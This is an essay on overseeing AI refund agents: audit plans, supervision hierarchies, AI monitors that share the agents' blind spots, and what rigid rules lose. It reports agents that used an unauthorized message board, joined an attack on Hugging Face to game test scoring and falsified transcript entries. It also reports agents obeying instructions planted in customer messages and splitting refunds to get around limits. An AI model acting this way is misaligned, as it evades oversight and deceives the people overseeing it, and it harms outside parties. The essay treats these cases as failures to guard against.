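In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. Organizations formalize their work and build internal control systems to make it auditable. Auditors can then check those systems and their records instead of the work itself. Power also argues that audits impose their own values and often harm the organizations they examine.

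The refund supervisor could easily make this mistake. Checking that a record is complete takes perhaps a minute, so the supervisor could check 180 records in three hours instead of reading 30 claims. If the supervisor found no problems, the upper bound would fall from 10% to 1.7%, but the new bound would apply to incomplete records rather than wrong decisions.

Power's thesis drew objections, including a critical but constructive review by Humphrey and Owen, *Debating the 'Power' of Audit* (2000). One objection is that audits vary too much for one argument to cover them all. For example, an auditor who reopens the customer's photo is checking the work as well as the record. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power looks back on criticisms of the thesis and points to a later model as an answer, from *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021). In that model,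 the audit trail shapes the people who produce it, disposing them to keep producing auditable accounts. Power adds in the 2021 paper that auditing doesn't necessarily undermine what an organization values and may even enhance it.

Something similar can happen with agents if the supervisor responds to every blank evidence field by instructing them to fill it in. Their records will improve whether or not their decisions do. But the supervisor also needs good records to find all the other claims affected by a fault. To keep the audit focused on the work, the supervisor should read the customer's message and the evidence, decide the claim, and only then open the agent's record.

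### A weekly audit plan

Three hours a day gives the supervisor 900 minutes a week for audits. The retailer could divide them like this:

| Task | Claims per week | Minutes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | 60 | 360 | Estimate the overall error rate |
| Risky or unusual claims | 40 | 240 | Find likely mistakes and rare triggers |
| Complaints | 15 | 90 | Find wrongful refusals |
| Planted mistakes | 10 | 60 | Measure what the supervisor misses |
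| Searching all records for sudden changes | – | 100 | Find changes that affect many claims |
| Tracing mistakes to similar claims | – | 50 | Find the extent of a shared fault |

With only 60 random audits a week, the supervisor needs ten weeks instead of four to reach a bound of 0.5%. A one-in-a-thousand mistake would also go unnoticed for about 83 working days if the supervisor relied on random audits alone. The retailer accepts these delays to find more of the mistakes it can anticipate. Software can grade test claims with known answers every night, so they take almost none of the supervisor's time.

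The retailer should decide in advance which audit findings require stopping the agents, because a supervisor with a growing queue will be tempted to let them continue.

| Finding | What to stop | What to do before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| An agent obeyed instructions in a customer's message | All forty agents | Block the trick and check recent payments for it |
| An agent got around a limit, such as by splitting a $300 refund in two | All forty agents | Close the gap in the payment system |
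| A record cites evidence the agent never opened | Claims that depend on that kind of evidence | Have software compare records with activity logs |
| Reruns repeat the same wrong decision | That kind of claim | Correct the rule and rerun past claims |
| Five or more mistakes in the week's 60 random audits | All forty agents | Find the causes and correct them |

The threshold of five is based on the retailer tolerating an error rate of 2%. At that rate, the supervisor would find five or more mistakes and stop the agents in fewer than one week in a hundred. If the rate rose to 10%, that would happen in about 73% of weeks. With a threshold of three, the supervisor would detect the rise more often, but would also stop the agents in about one week in eight when the rate was still 2%.

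If the supervisor catches fewer than half of the planted mistakes over four weeks, the problem is with the audits. The retailer should then have a second person repeat some recent audits, and run fewer agents until the results improve.

If the agents stop handling opened-box claims but continue with the rest, the supervisor can decide all 30 by hand in the three hours usually reserved for audits. If all forty agents stop all work, the supervisor can settle only a tenth of the day's claims, so the retailer will need the same borrowed staff as in a surge of escalations. After correcting the opened-box rule, the supervisor should read the first 30 claims the agents settle under it. Even if all 30 are right, the error rate for opened boxes could still be as high as 10%, so those claims should stay in the risky group for the next few weeks.

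## Placing supervisors between the person and the agents

Suppose the retailer expands to 160 refund agents, which settle 2,400 claims a day. If they still escalate 5%, a person has to review 120 claims a day, which takes 720 minutes. One supervisor has only half that time and would have none left for audits.

The retailer could hire three more supervisors, so that each of the four oversees forty agents. The four may treat late returns differently, so it might also put a head supervisor above them. Or it could keep one supervisor and add a coordinating agent, which assigns claims, answers the other agents' questions and decides most of the escalated claims itself. It could also add an AI monitor, a model that reviews the agents' work and flags anything that looks wrong.

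Agents that supervise other agents can become overloaded too. *Managing the Machine*, by Tambe, Gao and colleagues, quotes a warning from LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, that a growing system can overwhelm a single supervising agent and lead to bad decisions. LangGraph's suggested solution is to divide the agents into specialized teams in a hierarchy, which adds another level between the person and the work.

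### What gets lost between levels

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used levels of supervisors to explain why firms don't grow forever. A manager can oversee only so many people, so a bigger firm needs more levels and loses some control at each one. According to Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, Williamson was motivated partly by psychology experiments in which people passed a message along a chain. Information disappeared along the way, although each person was satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

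If each level passes on 90% of the intent it receives, three levels pass on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of what the top intended. In Williamson's model, this loss reduces output. With a span of forty, adding a level multiplies the number of workers by 40 but output by only 36. Wages grow about fortyfold, so at some point another level costs more than it brings in. The 90% is illustrative, and the model doesn't explain where the loss comes from.

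The retailer will probably lose more information on the way up to the supervisor than on the way down. All 160 agents can read the same instruction file, so the supervisor's rules reach them word for word unless a coordinating agent rewrites them. But if each agent summarizes its difficult claims and a coordinating agent summarizes those summaries, the customer's hospital stay may be left out before anyone senior hears of it. The supervisor can limit this by reading some of the original messages.

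Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied that the loss depends on how supervision works. In their model, employees whom a supervisor catches slacking lose pay for the time they didn't work. If checks are unannounced, one supervisor can keep many people working, because any of them might be checked at any time. The owner can check the supervisors in the same way, and the firm can repeat this at every level, so nothing in the model limits the firm's size.

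The result changes if employees know when someone is watching, because then they work only at those times. Keeping forty clerks at work for six hours would take 240 hours of watching. The supervisors would need 240 hours of watching too, and so on up to the owner, who doesn't have 240 hours.

Mookherjee also describes a later model by the economist Yingyi Qian, in which every supervisor's effort directly affects the firm's revenue. Losses then accumulate across levels again, but Mookherjee objects that the model doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on the workers.

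Whether a supervisor placed between the person and the agents adds errors depends on what it does. A coordinating agent that rewrites instructions or decides claims can turn a correct decision into a wrong one, so its mistakes add to the agents' own. A monitor that only reads finished claims can waste the person's time with false alarms, but missing an error leaves the claim as it was.

Agents have no pay to lose, so that part of Calvo and Wellisz's argument doesn't apply to them. The head supervisor should still audit finished decisions at random, including those of the human supervisors and any coordinating agent. In 360 minutes, the head supervisor could review half of the 120 escalated claims that the four supervisors decide each day.

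### Which supervisor should watch which agents

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a company that chooses how many agents to run and how to reward them. The agents are identical, respond to rewards and dislike variation in them. The company sees only a noisy measure of the team's output, not each agent's effort, and the noise grows faster than the team. An AI supervisor can use computing resources to reduce the noise. The company can't see how much the supervisor uses, so it has to reward the supervisor too.

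In this model, a better supervisor makes a larger team worthwhile. If measuring output becomes harder, the company should mainly shrink the team, and under some assumptions it shouldn't change the agents' rewards at all. A supervisor adds little when output is easy to measure, because a simple automatic check will do, or when output is so hard to measure that supervision costs too much.

Ray also finds that companies should match the best supervisors with the best workers. If the noise grows with the square of team size, profit under Ray's formulas is proportional to 1/(c³k), where c reflects the workers' costs and k the supervisor's. Suppose c is 1 for good workers and 2 for weak ones, and k is 1 for a good supervisor and 2 for a weak one. Total profit is then proportional to about 1.06 if the good supervisor gets the good workers, and about 0.63 if the good supervisor gets the weak ones.

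| The good supervisor gets | Profit from good workers | Profit from weak workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good workers | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| The weak workers | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The good workers' team is larger, so the company gains more by improving its supervision.

A retailer that wants to catch mistakes might do the opposite. Suppose two teams each settle 300 claims a day. The good team gets 1% wrong and the weak team 5%. One monitor catches 80% of mistakes and the other 40%. If the better monitor watches the good team, 9.6 mistakes a day get through, compared with 4.8 if it watches the weak team. Ray's result depends on the company maximizing profit and choosing the size of each team, while this example fixes both teams at 300 claims.

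Ray's paper is purely theoretical, and Ray acknowledges that it leaves out ethical constraints, wider social effects, and differences between agents and their tasks. It does treat dislike of risk as a rough stand-in for caring about safety, and finds that a company that cares more about safety monitors less because it also runs smaller teams, which need less monitoring.

The supervisor in the model is an AI system, so Ray says little about how many agents a person can handle. The model also assumes that errors in measuring output average to zero, so more monitoring always gives a more accurate picture. But a supervising agent that misreads the opened-box policy will be wrong in the same direction every time, however much computing power it uses.

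### What tests of agent teams measure

Researchers have begun testing ideas from human management on agents. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, December 1, 2026) reports the first findings of a project called Agent Management Science. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol worked on 23 research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that organized the work in phases solved 78%.

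Collaborating agents tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an "idea basin". The phased system explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. In another test, ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task and raised performance by up to 13 percentage points.

These results measure whether the agents succeeded at the task, not whether a person could have noticed a wrong answer or stopped the agents in time. A structure that solves more problems could be harder to oversee if it produces many more messages and intermediate results. The test was also small, so the difference between 57% and 78% amounts to about five problems.

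Other studies also find that the best structure depends on the work. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that how much a larger team helps depends on how the task divides into parts, and that centralized and decentralized teams have different weaknesses. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building software, using two models, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in score. Letting a single agent reason for longer was sometimes an alternative to adding a team.

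A coordinator seems more useful when agents compete for something. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users with everyday tasks. Groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. When agents shared a budget, naming a team leader and stating clear priorities helped. When they placed a group order, making them read their messages first fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning the task did.

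The refund agents settle their claims separately, so a coordinating agent would help little with most claims. It would help more if all 160 agents shared a daily limit on refunds and someone had to decide which customers could wait.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

With the original forty agents, an AI monitor could save the supervisor much attention. Suppose 12 of the 570 claims that the agents settle without escalating each day are wrong. A monitor reads all 570 and flags 80% of the wrong claims and 2% of the correct ones. The supervisor then reviews about 21 flagged claims a day, which takes 125 minutes, and finds around ten wrong ones. By comparison, 30 random audits a day would find a wrong claim only about every second day. The supervisor still has time for nine random audits.

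The calculation assumes that the monitor is equally good at spotting every kind of mistake. Lattimer and colleagues cite research showing that agents also share faults when their models are similar but not identical. A monitor built on the agents' model, or on one like it, may therefore miss the same mistakes the agents make. If the agents think the opened-box policy excludes customers who received the wrong item, the monitor may read it that way too and approve every refusal.

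Suppose six of the 12 daily mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares. The monitor misses all six and catches 80% of the rest, so it misses 7.2 mistakes a day in total, three times as many as before. If the retailer tests the monitor by planting only mistakes that don't involve the shared misunderstanding, it will still seem to catch 80%. Anthropic's permission classifier, which blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, could similarly miss more of the dangerous commands that don't resemble the planted ones.

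The retailer can make shared mistakes less likely by using a different company's model as the monitor. But both models can still misread a badly written rule, so it also helps to give the monitor different evidence, such as the warehouse's own record of what it shipped. The monitor should decide the claim before it sees the agent's decision, because models tend to agree with what they are told, even when it is wrong.

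Economists have studied a similar problem with human supervisors. Mookherjee describes a model by Jean Tirole in which a worker pays the supervisor to hide evidence from the owner. The owner can respond by rewarding supervisors who report what they find. Later models add outside auditors, or give supervisors overlapping areas so the owner can compare their reports. A monitor that shares the agents' misunderstanding will fail to report the evidence even without a bribe, and rewards won't help because it can't detect the problem.

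Comparing the findings of two monitors can help estimate how many wrong claims both missed. Suppose one finds eight wrong claims, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second monitor found half of the first one's eight, so it presumably finds about half of all wrong claims. That suggests there are about 12 in total, of which the two monitors together found ten. But this works only if the monitors miss claims independently. If there are some that neither can recognize, the estimate will be too low.

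A third monitor to check the first two would also need checking, so at some point a person has to check the work directly. The supervisor should keep auditing random claims that the monitor approved. In the example with the shared misunderstanding, the monitor flags 16 claims each day, which leaves the supervisor time for 14 audits. If the supervisor recognizes mistakes reliably, these audits will find one that the monitor missed about every five or six working days. If the retailer stops the audits because the monitor seems to be working, the misunderstanding could continue until enough customers complain.

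### Agents that organized themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests in which each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They mainly wanted to learn how the tests were scored, so they could get credit for tasks they couldn't solve.

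The agents also developed a management structure. One became a coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents often passed on parts of this work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments that originated with the coordinator. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says agents divided the labor among themselves, with some looking for weaknesses and others handling communication.

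Agents also accepted authority from each other. OpenAI describes an agent that recognized it shouldn't take a certain action against Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. But some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A supervisor who relies on such records could still reach the wrong conclusion. The investigators also had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

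OpenAI had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had at the time may have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

Information also didn't reach everyone who needed it. An internal team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know that the board existed or how much the agents were communicating. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring alert in June didn't stop the tests either. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who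 can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The tests ran with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from an unusually persistent internal model. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Refund agents with ordinary safeguards are therefore much less likely to do anything similar.

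But an organization chart wouldn't have shown the message board, and the retailer's chart may leave things out too. It would show forty agents reporting to one supervisor, with no contact with each other, but they can communicate if all forty can write notes on customers' accounts. One agent might write "no barcode photo needed" on an account because the customer's camera was broken, and another might follow the note months later when the same customer returns something else. By Graicunas's count, forty agents have 1,560 possible relationships of this kind, and the calculation that one person could supervise them was based on there being none.

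The supervisor should list every place where one agent can write something that another can read, and close the ones the work doesn't need. For those left open, software can record which notes an agent opened before each decision, so an auditor can trace a mistake to the agent that started it. The payment system should accept approvals only from the supervisor's own account, so an agent can't authorize a payment by telling another agent to go ahead.

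## What is lost when rules and audits replace judgment

The agents can refuse a customer who deserves a refund even when every rule and check at the retailer works as intended. Suppose a woman with an induction stove phones the retailer before ordering a $60 pan. The person who answers isn't sure the pan will work on her stove, and tells her to try it and send it back if it doesn't heat up. She buys the pan, and it doesn't heat up. The clerks who used to settle refunds knew that phone staff gave this advice and paid such claims for years, but nobody wrote the practice down.

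The agent that gets her claim applies the opened-box rule. The barcode matches her order, and the pan heats up on her neighbor's gas stove, so it isn't faulty. The agent could mark the claim "rule doesn't fit", but the stated reason for the rule is that the retailer can't sell opened items as new, and it can't sell her pan as new. She mentions the phone call, but the agent has no record of calls. It refuses the refund.

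The agent's record is complete, so the software accepts it. An AI monitor applying the same rule approves the refusal. If the supervisor happens to audit the claim, they see an opened pan that works and approve the refusal too. When the customer complains, the supervisor looks again and finds that the agent followed the rule. All four checks have approved a decision that breaks the retailer's own promise, and the refusal isn't counted as an error. If this happens once a day and each refusal loses a customer worth $60, the retailer loses $1,200 every 20 working days.

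### What the records leave out

The clerks knew something that no record contained. The political scientist James C. Scott described many losses of such knowledge in *Seeing Like a State* and restated his argument in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). He argued that a central office can't manage what it can't count and compare, so it records the few features it needs and ignores the rest.

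Scott's main example is forestry in 18th-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials measured forests by the timber and firewood they could sell. Their figures left out the leaves, nuts, bark and sap that local people used for fodder, food and medicine. Foresters then replanted the forests to suit the measurements, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. This gave steady, cheap yields for nearly a century. Then the soil that the old forest had built up ran out, and growth declined steeply. The official figures looked excellent for most of that time because nobody measured what was being damaged.

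The retailer's reason codes simplify claims in a similar way. The closest code for the pan is "changed mind", so the claim is recorded that way in the supervisor's totals. Scott thinks companies simplify at least as much as states do, but companies need their simplifications to be profitable. A retailer might therefore notice its mistake sooner than a forester, but only if it can connect the customers it loses to the code.

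Scott chose his cases to illustrate the argument, so they can't show how often simple records do harm. He also gives an example where a simple record helps. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other towns also have a Durham Road, so the name "Route 77" is more useful when someone needs an ambulance.

The economist Brad DeLong replied in Cato Unbound's *perhaps sometimes* (2010) that people the center can't see may be at the mercy of whoever has power locally. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian couldn't protect the tenants of the landowner Flavius Apion from beatings by Apion's men, partly because Apion also ran the emperor's bureaucracy. The retailer's unwritten practice could also be unfair, since phone staff may make the promise only to callers they like.

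To look for this loss, the supervisor can note any fact in an audited claim that mattered to the customer but has no field in the record. Scott's foresters had no easy way to do this across a whole forest, but a retailer can have a model read all 600 messages overnight and list what keeps coming up. If five customers in a week write that someone on the phone told them to try the item, that is worth investigating, though the search will miss customers who didn't think to mention it.

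### Cases no rule foresaw

Even a clerk who had never heard of the promise might have believed the customer and paid. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that welfare workers, police officers and other frontline staff effectively make policy, because they decide how general rules apply to each person. They need this freedom because cases vary more than rule-makers imagined.

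*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened when Dutch agencies removed officials' judgment from traffic enforcement. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let them off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Then the government moved most traffic offenses out of criminal law and had cameras and computers handle them. Driving 15 kilometers an hour over the limit now brought a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. A missing sign no longer helped the driver, because neither the law nor the collection agency had any way to take it into account.

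Letting frontline officials use their own judgment also did harm. When Dutch officials still decided student grants personally, a young woman could receive less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

Judgment can also wear down even if no one takes it away. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who worked as a receptionist at an antipoverty agency, describes how frontline workers under pressure each slide into a single attitude. Some become indifferent, some suspect every client of cheating, and some neglect most clients to devote themselves to a few. Colleagues with different attitudes can correct each other. Forty copies of one model probably share an attitude, so the retailer can't count on one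 agent to notice that another is too suspicious.

A month with no "rule doesn't fit" marks is a warning sign, especially if the retailer introduced new products that month. A more reliable check is to give some refused claims to a person who may depart from the rules. If that person would pay 5 of 20, the rules are missing something. The supervisor who handled the pan complaint could not have found this out, because they asked only whether the agent had followed the rule.

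### Discretion moves to the people who write the rules

Bovens and Zouridis mainly argue that the discretion Dutch officials lost moved to the designers of the computer systems, who had to decide what vague terms in the law meant and turn them into steps a computer could follow. The designers of the student grant system, for example, chose an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that a court later rejected. Their interpretation applied to every student, whereas an official who misread the rules would have affected only their own cases.

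The system designers decide most cases but never see an individual one. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit claims in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns people file each year.

At the retailer, the supervisor has this power. When they wrote "faulty" in the opened-box rule, they were thinking of broken items. They could have included items that don't work in the customer's home, which would have covered the pan. The supervisor probably didn't notice making a choice, but it decided the customer's claim months before she bought anything. A second person could read each new rule and list the words that people might reasonably interpret differently, which would take perhaps ten minutes.

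A 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that frontline staff in such agencies still had some freedom to interpret cases, but the computer system concealed it. Staff can also influence a decision through the information they enter. Refund agents have much more of this hidden discretion than the Dutch computers did, because choosing between "faulty" and "changed mind" largely decides the claim before the agent applies the rule. How the agent interprets those words depends partly on training that the retailer had no part in.

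The supervisor can detect hidden discretion by running the same 20 claims five times each with payments switched off. If a claim's reason code changes between runs, the agents are recording a judgment as a fact.

### When following the rule becomes the goal

The supervisor who rejected the complaint treated following the rule as the goal. The sociologist Robert Merton explains how this happens in an essay first published in 1940 and included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An organization needs reliable staff, so it encourages devotion to the rules, usually somewhat more than the work requires. Staff come to value the rules for themselves and forget what they are for. When a case arises that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, staff apply them anyway, and the discipline that generally makes the organization efficient makes it fail.

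Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. The naturalization bureau ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went on an American ship with an American expedition and stayed at its base, Little America. Treating the base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question, which the bureau had no authority to do.

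One anecdote can't establish how common this is, and much of Merton's explanation doesn't fit agents. He thought pensions and promotion by seniority made officials timid, and agents have neither. But supervisors can produce the same result by how they correct agents. If a supervisor edits the instructions whenever an audit finds a broken rule, but never when following a rule led to a bad result, then after a few months the agents will apply the rules more and more literally.

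Merton's account fits the supervisor much better than the agents. A supervisor can lose their job, and "the agent followed the policy" is a safe answer to give a manager. Power's point that auditors can end up checking records instead of the work applies here too.

For each audited claim, the supervisor can record both whether the agent followed the rules and whether the customer got the right result. If compliance rises from 95% to 99% over three months but the share of right results doesn't change, the extra compliance hasn't improved outcomes. A supervisor who does 150 audits in a week and never writes "followed the rule, wrong result" probably isn't checking the results.

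### The supervisor's own skill

Answering that question takes knowledge of refunds that the rules don't provide. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), warned that people lose such knowledge when they only supervise. She wrote about automated industrial plants, where operators watched the controls and took over when something went wrong. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may no longer be able to run the plant well. Yet running it when it is behaving strangely takes more skill than running it on a normal day.

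In Bainbridge's view, theoretical training is a poor substitute for practice, because operators develop the knowledge they need by using it and seeing whether it works. They can't rely on written procedures either, because procedures never cover every situation. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. The most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

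Bainbridge also reported a concern that the operators of the time were relying on skills they had learned when they ran plants by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have those skills. The same could easily happen at the retailer. If the first supervisor of the refund agents used to settle claims as a clerk, they may remember the promise about trying pans and catch the mistake in an audit. Their replacement, who has only ever read the rules, will approve the refusal. The retailer would then record fewer errors after the experienced supervisor leaves, because its audits would miss this one.

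The evidence Bainbridge cites on fading skills comes mostly from controlling machinery. Deciding whether to believe a customer is a different skill, and may fade more slowly or not at all. The retailer can test whether it is fading. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, suggest giving reviewers finished work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. A supervisor who needs 12 minutes to reconstruct a claim that used to take 6, or who can name the rule but can't explain why the retailer has it, is losing their understanding of the work.

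### How 17 developers review code they didn't write

Software developers have supervised agents for longer than most people, so their experience offers early evidence of how people review agents' work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used agents daily. The developers put much of their effort into instructions and planning before the agent started, and rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the result, they often relied on substitutes for reading the code.

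Several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One said he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one thought developers could ignore the code entirely if people guaranteed the quality of the tests. Some skimmed, for example by checking function names or comparing the agent's actions with its own summary.

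Developers also trusted agents more in areas they knew less about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit." Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though agents with a shared fault would also agree.

One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Others checked carefully when changing an existing product but let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

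The researchers disagreed at first about whether these habits were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. They came to see them as imperfect but necessary, and write that they are "not lazy shortcuts". There is a good case for this view, because a developer who reads everything gives up most of the time the agent saved, and running a test often reveals more about a program than reading it does.

Plans, tests and summaries can each look fine when the work isn't. An agent can depart from its plan, tests can omit a requirement that nobody wrote down, and a summary is written by the same agent whose work is under review. Relying on these checks also leads to more reliance on them. One developer who wanted to change a font size first had to spend a long time understanding the code, because an agent had written it. Someone in that position has even more reason to trust the tests next time. This may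 also be why the dashboard in the ParallelPilot study didn't make developers feel significantly more in control.

The interviews don't show which reading is right, because nobody measured how many mistakes the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents now do much longer tasks, so developers probably rely on these substitutes more than they did then. A team can check whether its own reliance on them is sensible by having someone carefully read ten changes a month that passed all their tests.

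### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation" when agents produce work faster than people can examine it. Reviewers begin to trust the output, tire of repeated requests, stop engaging and eventually lose the skills they need. This can happen long before a serious mistake gets through, because a saturated reviewer still clears the queue. The report therefore recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. When the work exceeds that limit, the organization should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. For the refund supervisor, the limit would be about 30 escalated claims a day.

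*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) similarly argues that when volume stays above capacity, review happens in name only, and that the remedy is to limit what enters review. But an AI system choosing what to keep out may make the mistakes the review was supposed to catch, and a person making that choice uses up the time the limit was supposed to save. A simpler option for the retailer is to run fewer agents.

Both documents are arguments about how review fails, and neither contains new measurements of when it fails. The limit of 30 therefore comes from the supervisor's timetable, not from a study of fatigue.

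Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further, claiming that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. They base this on a review of existing work, including studies in which people who used AI relied on it too much or thought less critically, early results showing reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, and developers' complaints that supervision is dull. They also cite the interviews with 17 developers, which Passi helped analyze, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

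Much of this evidence concerns people using AI for their own tasks. It makes a decline among supervisors plausible. A stronger test would follow agent supervisors for a year and compare how many planted mistakes they catch at the start and at the end.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired people approve whatever has a confident, easy summary, training will produce more such summaries, which make it even easier to approve without thinking. The paper doesn't show that this has happened. A retailer could create a small version of this loop on its own if it chose between sets of instructions by how often the supervisor overturned a decision.

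One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent acts and asks them to authorize it, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Their reply to the objection that better-aligned agents will need less oversight is that nobody has demonstrated this yet. That is fair, but it doesn't show how much skill each job needs. If agents settle ordinary claims more accurately than the supervisor does, it matters little that the supervisor is getting worse at them. The loss matters when the supervisor writes a new rule or faces a case like the pan.

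### What the retailer gains

The rules and records that hid the promise also make the mistake easy to repair once somebody discovers it. The supervisor can change the rule, and software can list every refusal under the old one in which the customer mentioned a call. If there are 60, and each takes two minutes to confirm, the retailer can pay all of those customers after two hours' work. If forty clerks had each followed their own habits, some would have paid and others refused, and the retailer might never have learned which customers it owed.

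Rules also protect people from the prejudices of whoever handles their case. Bovens and Zouridis point out that a computer won't look out of the window to see whether a student came by car. They cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when officials had the full support of expert systems. Merton points out that rules also protect staff from arbitrary superiors. Formulas often predict at least as well as experts, so replacing someone's judgment with a rule may not reduce accuracy.

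Equal treatment is a benefit, even though it doesn't make a decision right. The agents refused all 60 customers in the same way, which was equally unfair to each of them. But an honest customer with poor spelling or a foreign name is better off if every claim gets the same test, at least if the agents ignore those things. The retailer can check by changing only the name on some old claims and having the agents process them again.

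### What it costs to keep some judgment

The supervisor can recover part of what the rules and audits lose, but doing so takes time from other work. The table gives a possible weekly budget for the 1,800 minutes the supervisor has for oversight.

| Countermeasure | Minutes per week |
|---|---|
| Investigate five refusals in full, at 20 minutes each | 100 |
| Settle three claims a day by hand | 90 |
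| Answer phones for one day every three months | 28 |
| Decide two claims a day that agents mark "rule doesn't fit" | 60 |
| Test one rule a month by removing it | 15 |
| **Total** | **293** |

In a full investigation, unlike an audit, the supervisor goes beyond the evidence in the file. They call the customer, ask colleagues, and consider whether the rule itself gave the right result. If the agents refuse 30 claims a day, five investigations a week would take about six weeks on average to find a pan claim, which is slow, but the ordinary audits would never have found it.

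Settling claims by hand follows Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the plant themselves for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI and rotation between tasks, and Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people. The refund supervisor already decides late returns and suspected fraud, so the three claims they settle by hand each day should be about damaged goods and opened boxes. They should decide each claim before seeing what an agent would do. A day on the phones takes 360 minutes a quarter and is the most likely way for them to hear someone promise a customer that she can try a pan.

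Customers, like agents, need a way to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents about AI agents, with one researcher doing most of the classifying. Thirty-seven clearly described how a system records what agents do, but only two clearly described how to repair a wrong action, and only one clearly described how an affected person could challenge it. Companies may have procedures they haven't published. Still, one of the paper's examples is a retail or airline agent that, much like the refund agent, follows company policy and leaves the customer with no recourse.

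The audit plan already includes 90 minutes a week for 15 complaints. That is enough if the supervisor asks what should have happened in each case and has the authority to make payments the rule doesn't allow. Some dishonest customers will learn that complaining works. The supervisor can limit the damage by recording each exception and its reason, as they already do for late returns.

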